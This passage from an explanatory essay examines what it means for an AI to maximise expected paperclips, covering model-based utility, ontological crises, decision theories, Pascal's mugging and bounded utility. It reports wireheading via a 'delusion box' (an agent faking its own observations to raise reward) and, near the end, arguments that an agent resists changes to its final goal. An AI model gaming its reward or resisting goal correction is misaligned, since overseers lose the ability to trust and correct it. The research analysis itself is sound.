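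If honest work brings an average reward of 0.6, for example, the agent will use the box when P is above about 0.71. It might use the box at a lower P, because the argument makes the most favourable assumptions about honest work.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is to receive certain observations would also use the box, as would one that wants to predict its next observation correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, presumably because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, but they apply whatever prior the agent starts with. He compares using the box to *wireheading*, a name that comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat to keep activating a wire in their brain's pleasure centre.

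### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then scores the state of the world according to that model. He gives the example of his dogs, whom he can neither see nor hear as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content that they are reasonably happy.

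The agent can't be sure what state the world is in, so it averages over the possibilities:

U(history) = sum over all *z* of P(*z* given the history and the model) × U(history, *z*)

Here *z* is one way that the hidden parts of the world might have developed. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 clips and then puts up the photograph of a million clips. The history now contains both the image of a million clips and the action of putting it up. Given both, under the model there are almost certainly still only 1,000 clips, so the utility stays at about 1,000. The agent can foresee this, so it has no reason to put up the photograph.

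Such an agent may even have a reason to avoid the delusion box. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the position of a switch, and 0 otherwise. The switch moves at random every fourth step and stays still in between. An agent that watches the switch can match it on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that used the box would lose track of the switch and average only 0.5.

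That incentive depends on the world being hard to predict. An agent with an accurate model of a world without randomness can predict what will happen without looking, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard demonstrates his remedy with two small examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The remedy also requires a good model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer and might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

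### Finding paperclips in a learned model

When programmers write the model themselves, as they could for chess, they can say exactly which part of it the utility function should count. When the agent learns its own model, they have to describe paperclips in advance and rely on the description matching something in the model. Hibbard suggests using text, images or mathematical definitions. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. He expects the approach to work for agents designed to act in the physical world, because their designers already know a lot about that world.

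Yudkowsky thinks the problem is hard even for a very precise goal. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses diamond instead of paperclips because diamond has a clear definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the agent's utility is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. He calls it an open problem to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even for a computer larger than physics allows.

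AIXI illustrates the difficulty. We know what the outputs of its programs mean, because they have to match the signals from its webcam, but we don't know how each program represents anything else. One program might simulate every atom in the room in a format that nobody can read. In an extreme case from Arbital, a program predicts the webcam's signals by simulating a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and starts predicting them. To count the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had already counted the diamonds.

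This limits what we can learn from AIXI about arbitrary goals. A model-based utility function would fit Wyeth and Hutter's version, since the history determines how many paperclips the agent thinks there are. But someone still has to work out which function of the history that is, and replacing "cured patients" with "paperclips" in an English sentence doesn't specify it.

Arbital replies that the orthogonality thesis need not hold for every agent design. This seems right, and people clearly care about things they can't currently see. Christiano gives some weight to a more practical worry, that powerful systems might be able to keep only goals about their sense data, because training may not be able to supervise any others properly.

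### When the agent's physics changes

Even if an agent can find paperclips in its model of the world, it may later replace that model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms as basic objects, the utility function no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, because an agent's *ontology* is its account of what exists.

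An agent that could not adopt the new model would behave even more strangely. Arbital describes a diamond maximiser that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. It ignores the diamonds its makers had in mind because they don't fit its definition of diamond.

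De Blanc's solution is to translate the old utility function into the new model. Each state in the new model corresponds to one or more states in the old one, and its utility is the average of theirs, weighted by probability. A program searches for the translation that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. Ideally, we could take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get the same answer as if we had used the new model throughout. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations.

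He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end but can't tell the middle positions apart. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation matched the new ends with the old ends and treated the new middle position as about equally likely to be the old second or third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the old third position, the new fourth position would have had a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5.

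The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the end. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. Yudkowsky also expects the problem to arise long before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might change how it represents paperclips just because another way was quicker to compute.

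People experience something similar when they learn that their friends are made of atoms. Some find this distressing, but most still care about their friends. A goal can therefore survive a change of ontology, although neither de Blanc nor Yudkowsky has a general formula for how a goal should carry over.

### What counts as a paperclip

A more detailed model can also reveal cases that the original goal didn't cover. Once a diamond maximiser learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but a definition written before neutrons were discovered could not have settled the question.

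For a paperclip maximiser, a borderline case might be a piece of steel with exactly the shape of a paperclip but only a thousandth of its length, width and thickness. It could never hold sheets of paper together, but it would need only a billionth of the steel. If it counts as a paperclip, the agent can make a billion times as many from the same material and has no reason to make any of the usual size. Suppose the agent treats whether the tiny clips count as another uncertainty, and gives it a probability of only 1 per cent. It would still expect ten million times as many paperclips from making tiny clips as from making ordinary ones.

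The agent could know everything about the tiny clips and still have to decide whether to count them as paperclips. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We might agree on all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about it. The utility function has to include an answer to such questions, and the agent's behaviour could depend almost entirely on that answer.

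### "If I did A"

An agent also has to predict what would happen if it took each action. This seems simple for an agent that stands outside its world, as AIXI does. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. A real agent is an *embedded agent*, made of the same material as everything else. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of an agent whose hardware might overheat if it thinks too hard. A model that treats the agent's action as a single event, leaving out the transistors that produce it, may miss the overheating.

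The problem is harder if the agent and its world are deterministic. The agent will take exactly one of the actions it considers. To compare that action with the others, it has to imagine itself, a deterministic part of the world, doing something it will not do.

The expected-utility formula uses the probability of each outcome *given* an action. If the agent already knows that it will run its old machine, the probability that it builds a new one is zero, and a probability given an event of probability zero is undefined. Leaving the agent slightly unsure of its own choice doesn't fully solve this. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Suppose a working agent could get 1,800 clips from the new machine, but a damaged one would get only 500. Given that the agent builds the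 new machine, it is probably damaged, so the formula gives the new machine an expected value close to 500 clips, and the old machine's 1,000 looks better.

Reasoning with logical proofs leads to a different mistake. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Suppose a machine makes 3,000 clips on its high setting, 2,000 on medium and 1,000 on low, and a simple program always chooses low. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure for finding which setting would have been best for the program to choose. It starts with the best result, 3,000 clips, and looks for a setting that provably leads to it. Since the program provably never chooses medium, the procedure can prove "if the program chooses medium, the machine makes 3,000 clips". If it finds this proof before considering high, it recommends medium, which actually makes 1,000 fewer clips than high.

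This procedure is safe when it reasons about its own choice. If it could prove that it would not choose medium, it could also prove that medium leads to the best result, so it would choose medium and contradict the proof. No such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent. Other ways of searching for proofs lack this protection. An agent might conclude "if I build the new machine, I will get no clips" and so run the old one. Because the agent never builds the new machine, its conclusion is vacuously true, and nothing the agent later sees will contradict it.

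*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls an example of this kind the five-and-ten problem, after a choice between five and ten dollars. It reports that neither using probabilities nor forcing the agent to try random actions reliably leads to sensible choices. An outsider can easily see that a different agent would have done better, but only by first separating the agent from the rest of the world so that another can be imagined in its place, and an agent inside the world does not start with that separation.

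### Newcomb's problem

Even when every action has a probability above zero, "expected utility" can mean two things. The two meanings differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. In a paperclip version, a clear box contains 1,000 clips, and the agent can take either a closed box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time puts a million clips in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Clips that the agent doesn't take are destroyed.

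*Evidential decision theory* applies the formula as it stands, as Jeffrey did:

EU(closed box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

EU(both) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

*Causal decision theory* counts only what the action would bring about. It treats the choice as if someone had reached in and set it from outside, without changing anything that happened earlier. The contents of the closed box are already settled, so the probability *q* that it is full is the same whatever the agent does:

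EU(closed box only) = *q* × 1,000,000

EU(both) = *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Causal reasoning therefore favours taking both boxes for every value of *q*. Evidential reasoning favours taking only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance.

Agents that take one box usually end up with a million clips, and those that take both usually end up with 1,000. A defender of causal reasoning can reply that the predictor is rewarding a foolish disposition, because whatever was in the closed box, taking both would have given each agent 1,000 more clips than taking the closed box alone. So two agents could have the same beliefs, value every clip equally and still act differently, although both maximise the expected number of paperclips in some sense.

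Evidential reasoning has its own problem, which the philosopher David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that invests in a company and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The message explains this setup, so the agent can work out that paying would mean there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing would mean there is one and it loses $150 million.

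An evidential agent therefore pays, even though paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Agents that would pay get the message 99.6 per cent of the time and lose about $100.2 million on average, while agents that would refuse lose only $0.6 million.

Causal reasoning does badly when an agent meets its own copy. Suppose each copy gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent treats its copy's choice as fixed, so it defects, which earns it $1 more whatever the copy does. The copy does the same, and each gets $1 instead of $2. Two copies of a paperclip maximiser would avoid this, because each cares about the total number of clips, not who gets them. But a maximiser could still face the dilemma with an agent that reasons the same way but has a different goal.

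A causal agent that knew it was about to be copied would prefer to rewrite itself so that it cooperated. After the copying, it would see no benefit in rewriting itself, because it would treat the copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same at both times, so they can't explain why its choice changes. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility does not determine the best action until we add a rule for working out what would happen if the agent took each action.

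### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Two copies of an agent compute the same function, so they make the same choice. The agent therefore compares $2 if both cooperate with $1 if both defect, and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is accurate because it has worked out, at least approximately, what the function outputs, so the agent takes only the closed box. But the function doesn't affect whether a company has a scandal, so the agent refuses to pay the researcher.

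Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their theory does better than both rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. After they arrive, paying would bring him no benefit, so causal and evidential agents would keep their money. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind, but she rescues a functional agent because she predicts that it will pay.

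The theory still needs an account of what would be true if a function had a different output from the one it has, which is as impossible as 2 + 2 making 5. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this problem for *updateless decision theory*, a similar, earlier proposal that Wei Dai made in 2009. The agent would need to recognise its own algorithm even when written in another programming language, and to work out how its choice relates to an opponent that copies it only 80 per cent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory general method for this.

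Being able to predict others can also be a handicap. In another example, a person and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The person knows that the agent will predict their choice perfectly, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because anything higher would get it nothing.

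### Embedded versions of AIXI

Standard AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its actions as free choices. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world, which they call *Joint AIXI*. It considers programs that produce the whole history, including its own actions, so one program can describe both the agent and its environment. An action then counts as evidence about which program is correct, which makes the agent's reasoning evidential.

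This can spoil its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action, like a light that is on whenever the agent presses a button. They prove that for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. No program could generate such a sequence, but Joint AIXI's own actions don't come from any of the programs it considers either. Nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence. If it scales up its probabilities so that they add to one, it does learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also works for environments with randomness is an open problem.

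An older approach gives the programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. With one, an agent can consider environments that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable. However, the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general theory of *embedded Bayesian agents*, which have beliefs about *universes*. Each universe describes how the agent and its surroundings behave. If an agent gives the true universe a probability above zero, its predictions become accurate over time. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent itself, and may contain others that are trying to predict it. Meulemans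 and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. Agents that use it can predict one another without an endless chain of "I think that you think that I think".

They avoid undefined probabilities by requiring the agent to give every possible history some probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But an agent that considers a very unlikely action may still take it as evidence that it lives in that random universe, much as the earlier agent took its best action as evidence of cosmic rays.

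Embedded Bayesian agents use evidential reasoning, so they cooperate with their copies. They also tend to expect other agents to resemble them, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly for these benefits, and partly because current AI models predict which events follow which and don't easily represent an intervention from outside. They leave out functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise in their setting. Their agents therefore seem likely to pay the researcher who asks for $100 million.

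Joint AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents still maximise rewards that arrive through their senses, so they could choose to use a delusion box. To give them a utility function that counts paperclips instead, we would again have to work out where the paperclips are, because a universe in this theory specifies only the probabilities of actions and percepts.

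## When no action has the highest expected value

An agent could know exactly what counts as a paperclip and how its actions affect the world, and still be unable to pick the action with the highest expected number of clips. Sometimes the expected number is infinite or undefined, and sometimes every action is worse than some other action. In other cases there is a best action, but it is best only because of a possibility so unlikely that the choice looks absurd.

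### A lottery with no fair price

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the machine makes 2^*n* clips. The agent gets 2 clips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

EU(lottery) = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so the expected number of clips is infinite. The agent would give up any finite pile of clips to play this lottery, known as the St Petersburg game, even though it would have a 75 per cent chance of getting four clips or fewer. If the lottery destroyed clips instead of making them whenever the number of tosses was odd, the sum would be −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 and so on, which never settles on any value.

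A second machine that always makes one more clip than the first is clearly better, but its expected number of clips is also infinite, so the formula doesn't rank it higher. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't cover lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, as the forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out.

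We could add a rule that the agent prefers whatever is guaranteed to give it more. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes how such an agent can still lose out. In a paperclip version, the agent has ticket A for one lottery. Someone across town offers to exchange it for 100 clips and ticket B, which is for a separate but identical lottery. The trip uses up 50 clips, so the agent goes. When it arrives, it learns that B has won 16 clips. The swap would now bring it 116 clips, while A still has an infinite expected value, so the agent keeps A and goes home with 50 fewer clips than it started with. It would have done the same whatever B had won, because every possible prize is finite.

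An agent that foresaw this would stay at home, but it could still lose clips to a different offer. Suppose the owner of B plans to visit, reveal what A has paid, and then offer B in exchange for A plus 100 clips. The agent knows that it will accept, because A will by then be worth only a finite number of clips. For now, it sees that swap as a loss of 100 clips, so it pays 50 to cancel the visit. It could have kept all its clips by letting the visitor come and refusing the swap.

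Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a principle the agent violates. If one option is better than another given every possible answer to some question, it should be better overall, even when there are infinitely many possible answers. Given any result for A, the agent prefers B, and given any result for B, it prefers A, so to satisfy the principle it would have to prefer each to the other, which is impossible. So an agent can maximise expected utility in every choice with finitely many outcomes and still be open to exploitation.

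### De Blanc's theorem

The agent could try to avoid strange lotteries. But if its beliefs are as broad as AIXI's, every policy may amount to one. The theorem in de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, makes four assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero.
- A program can calculate, from an environment's description, a positive number that its probability is never below.
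- The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find series of perceptions that guarantee as much of it as we like.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same sense, expected utility is always undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives a simpler result for an agent that feeds a number into an unknown function and cares about the number that comes out. If the agent's utility function is computable, the expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded.

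The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers:

1. List all programs in order, and let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before stopping.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, some computable function F would always be larger than B, after we add a constant if necessary. We could then write a program that finds its own place in the list and prints the value of F there. B would be at least that large at that place, which is a contradiction.
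3. For each program that prints a number, construct an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then provides at least that much utility.
4. The second assumption sets a computable limit on how fast the probabilities of these environments can shrink. By step 2, their utilities outgrow that limit infinitely often.
5. Each time this happens, probability times utility is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

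More evidence doesn't help, because these environments are consistent with whatever the agent has already seen. They also don't depend on its actions, so they add the same enormous terms to every policy's expected value. An agent that counts the clips it sees, with no upper limit, would expect infinitely many whether it ran its factory or destroyed it. AIXI avoids this because it has finitely many possible percepts and a finite lifetime, which together limit its total reward.

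De Blanc calls the third assumption perhaps the most questionable. It isn't true of the standard maximiser, which cares about clips it will never see, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. He thinks the argument may extend to other utility functions. It seems likely to extend to one that counts paperclips, since a short program can also describe a world with an enormous number of them.

### Always better to wait

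Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which every outcome is finite and certain, but no policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can start its factory only once. If it starts on day *t*, the factory makes 1 − 1/*t* tonnes of clips. Starting on day 2 yields half a tonne, and starting on day 10 yields 0.9 tonnes. Starting a day later is always better, but an agent that never starts makes no clips.

This happens because the utility function isn't continuous. However long the agent has waited, it might still get almost a tonne or nothing. An agent that compares only today with tomorrow will wait forever.

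The agent could instead accept a nearly optimal policy. If it accepts anything within a kilogram of the one-tonne limit, it can start on day 1,000. Someone has to choose this margin, but they can make the loss as small as they like. Strictly speaking, the agent is then no longer a maximiser. Even the LessWrong definition of a bounded maximiser requires it to prefer the better of two actions it has evaluated, and this agent knows that day 1,001 is better than day 1,000. That seems forgivable, and Russell and Isaacs also think it isn't especially blameworthy to choose a worse option when every option is worse than some other.

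This repair works only if the expected values have an upper limit. If each day's delay doubled the factory's output, then whenever the agent started, it would get only half of what it could have had by waiting one more day.

### Pascal's mugging

A stranger asks the agent for five clips and promises to use powers from outside our universe to make *N* clips in return. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the stranger keeping this promise, it should hand over the five clips whenever *p* × *N* is more than 5. Even if *p* is one in 10^100, a promise of 10^101 clips is enough.

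Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth a wager. Larger promises are less believable, but under a prior based on program length, their probability falls more slowly than their size grows. In the notation Yudkowsky uses, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Writing 3^^^3 takes only a few symbols, so the prior can't give a promise of that size a probability anywhere near as small as one in 3^^^3.

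The agent might suspect that paying would instead destroy clips. But unless the two possibilities balance almost exactly, the tiny difference between their probabilities still outweighs everything else. The agent can also think of such possibilities itself, without a stranger suggesting them.

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), the victim says that his utility is unbounded, that two days of happy life are twice as good as one, and that he rejects risk aversion and discounting. The expected paperclip maximiser has all these features by definition, with clips in place of happy days. A commenter in the forum discussion *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* concludes that an agent that literally maximises the expected number of clips will always pay the mugger.

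One response is to change the agent's beliefs but not its goal, which could mean giving the promise a probability far below one in *N*. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* objects that the agent would then have to dismiss the stranger's claim whatever it saw, even if he snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared in the sky. The economist Robin Hanson suggests a milder penalty, proportional to the size of the claimed effect. How seriously the agent takes the stranger then depends on the strength of the evidence, not on how many clips he promises. Yudkowsky finds this an odd state of mind but knows of no better prior than one that penalises both large effects and complexity.

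Hanson's reasoning is about observers. If the fate of *N* people depends on one of them, few people can be in that one person's position. It isn't clear that this reasoning extends to paperclips, which observe nothing. If it does, the agent could refuse the stranger and still be an expected paperclip maximiser in the original sense.

### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Perhaps the agent is right to pay, and our intuitions are wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that refusing has a price. They imagine a devil who offers a dying person a series of trades. In a paperclip version, the agent starts with one clip for certain. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and reduces the probability of getting it by 0.1 per cent. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the agent has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting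 anything. A theory of how to value such gambles must therefore be one of the following:

- *Reckless*: for any chance, however small, some prize is large enough to be worth more than a given certain benefit.
- *Timid*: at some point, no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- *Non-transitive*: each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

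An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Buchak's theory of risk doesn't change this, because a large enough prize still makes up for the lower weight the theory gives to unlikely gains.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, in moral choice. In his example, someone with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. He distrusts the intuition against funding the research because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

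Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to stranger results. Either multiplying all the stakes by the same number can reverse a preference, or an arbitrarily small difference in probability can matter more than any difference in value. Worse, our choices may depend on events they can't affect. Suppose we would choose a certain benefit over a long shot, but are very unsure how much good or bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot gives us at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some, so we have to prefer it. Yet we know that if we studied the history, we would stop preferring the long shot, whatever we found.

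This last argument requires that there be no limit to how bad the past could have been. The number of paperclips can't fall below zero, so a certain gain of clips guarantees a minimum total that the long shot doesn't. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent that only counts clips.

Beckstead and Thomas think recklessness is also hard to accept. For any reckless theory, they can construct a lottery like the coin-tossing one. The theory must either rank this lottery above each of its possible prizes or deny that an option guaranteed to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. A reckless agent would also prefer any chance of infinitely many clips, however small, to a guarantee of any finite number.

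Russell and Isaacs see the losses over tickets as evidence that reckless preferences are irrational, but they aren't sure. They consider a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of enough extra years of life. His preferences seem coherent, yet we could build a lottery from them that leads him to the same kind of loss.

The maximiser is reckless because its utility is linear in clips. The tickets seem a more serious problem for it than the mugging. Paying the stranger looks foolish to us but is right by the agent's own standard, whereas travelling across town for nothing loses clips and so is a mistake by that standard.

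### Putting a ceiling on utility

A bounded utility function makes every expectation finite, and de Blanc suggests it may be the simplest solution. The agent can still always prefer more clips to fewer. A comment in *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* gives the example of 1 − 1/2^*n* for *n* clips, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. This function levels off so quickly that the agent would choose one certain clip over a 49 per cent chance of any larger number.

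A function that levels off more slowly has another odd effect. Let the utility of *n* clips be *n* / (*n* + 1,000), and offer the agent either 1,000 clips for certain or a 40 per cent chance of a million. If there are no other clips in the world:

EU(certain) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5

EU(gamble) = 0.4 × 1,000,000 / 1,001,000 ≈ 0.400

If 9,000 clips already exist:

EU(certain) = 10,000 / 11,000 ≈ 0.909

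EU(gamble) = 0.4 × 1,009,000 / 1,010,000 + 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.940

So the agent takes the certain clips in the first case and gambles in the second, although its choice doesn't affect the 9,000 clips, which could be in a distant galaxy or an ancient tomb. The original maximiser would ignore them. A commenter on *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* makes the same point with a different bounded function.

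A ceiling also doesn't stop unlikely possibilities from guiding the agent. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia in which a bounded theory might favour a policy that helps a few people, and only if an improbable conspiracy theory about the past is true, over one that modestly helps everyone alive. Similarly, suppose the agent's records show a billion clips, but there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the records are false and it has none. With the same utility function, another billion clips would add only about 0.0000005 to its utility if the records are right. A thousand clips that it would get only if the records are false would add about 0.000005 to its expected utility, ten times as much, so it would prefer those.

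We could set the ceiling very high. An agent whose utility equals the number of clips up to 10^60, and stays level after that, would behave like the original in almost every choice. But it would also give the stranger five clips for any chance above 5 in 10^60 of reaching the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling makes the agent harder to mug but also more timid in ordinary choices.

An agent with bounded utility is no longer an expected paperclip maximiser in the original sense, because it turns down some gambles with more expected clips. A ceiling on utility also doesn't solve the problem of the factory that is always worth starting later, because that factory never makes more than a tonne anyway.

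### Discounting and ignoring small probabilities

Discounting solves that problem. If clips lose 2 per cent of their value for each day the agent waits for them, the best day to start the factory is day 8. Discounting at a fixed rate also keeps the total finite if there is a limit on how many clips can appear each day. However, a clip made a year from now would count for less than a thousandth of a clip made today, whereas the original maximiser doesn't discount at all. The discounting agent would also still pay a stranger who promised to deliver 3^^^3 clips tomorrow.

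The agent could instead ignore any outcome with a probability below, say, one in a million. The coin-tossing lottery would then be worth 19 clips, because only the first 19 prizes are likely enough to count. But an outcome's probability depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If a factory is equally likely to make any number of clips from 1 to 10 million, each exact number has a probability of one in 10 million, and the agent would ignore them all.

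Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the best and worst outcomes, up to a threshold probability at each end of the range, except to break ties. Even so, a gamble whose chance of yielding 10^80 clips is just below the threshold would be no better than one whose chance of yielding a single clip is just above it. Small risks can also add up. If each run of a machine has a one in two million chance of destroying the factory, an agent that ignored this risk every time would have a 63 per cent chance of losing the factory within two million runs.

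Another proposal in *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* is to maximise the median number of clips, which the agent has an even chance of exceeding. An agent that did this would refuse the stranger, but it would also accept a 60 per cent chance of gaining one clip and a 40 per cent chance of losing a million. An agent that follows rules like these is not an expected paperclip maximiser, because the rules replace the average that defines one.

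### A finite universe

Physics might make these repairs unnecessary. If the agent can reach only a finite amount of matter, there is a maximum number of clips it can make, perhaps 10^60. If each clip can also last only a limited time, the total number of clip-seconds is limited too. An agent that was certain of these limits could keep its linear utility function and get a finite expectation for every action. If it also had a last day on which it could act, there would be a best day to start the factory.

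But the agent shouldn't be certain, because its physics might be wrong. Wilkinson makes the same point about the research into happy lives in the distant future, which would succeed only if the universe had a structure it probably lacks. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one in 10^30 to a different physics that would let it make 10^100 clips. That possibility adds 10^70 clips to its expectation, ten billion times the 10^60 it thinks it can make. If it also considers theories that allow more and more clips, its expectations may become infinite again.

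If every action leaves some chance of infinitely many clips, every action has an infinite expected value. The agent could then pick the action that makes infinitely many clips most likely, and use finite numbers of clips only to break ties. This would be an extra rule, since the original definition doesn't rank infinite expected values. The rule might lead the agent to neglect its factory and spend its time on speculative physics.

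De Blanc suggests that the agent might not need to consider every computable environment. It could assign zero probability to any physics that allows more than 10^60 clips. It would still maximise the expected number of clips in the original sense, but conditionalisation can never raise a probability of zero above zero. If the agent then found a way to make 10^61 clips, it would have to explain the evidence some other way, like the diamond maximiser that could believe only in classical atoms.

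## Keeping the goal fixed over time

A paperclip maximiser that is part of the world could access its own code and change its goal. The usual argument that it wouldn't do so starts with a human example. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* describes offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone murdered, and he expects that taking the pill would lead him to murder people, so he refuses. He would approve of the murders afterwards, but he decides whether to take the pill using the preferences he has now.

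Suppose a maximiser's factory can make 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 thumbtacks a day for 100 days, and the agent considers switching its goal to thumbtacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that the agent hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still judges the switch by the number of paperclips that would result. Keeping the goal leads to 100,000 paperclips and switching leads to none, so the agent keeps its goal.

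The argument applies only to final goals, since the agent drops instrumental goals when they stop helping. The final goal must also concern the future, since an agent that cared only about clips made in the next minute would lose nothing by switching to thumbtacks after that. Bostrom thinks that for software that can copy itself, keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a copy with the same goal can carry on the work. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly selected desires have some bias towards keeping them.

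### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

The argument assumes that the agent foresees what a change of goal would do and judges the result by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show what happens when either assumption fails. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. They compare three agents:

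- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy would choose them, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that whatever policy it switches to will choose its later actions.

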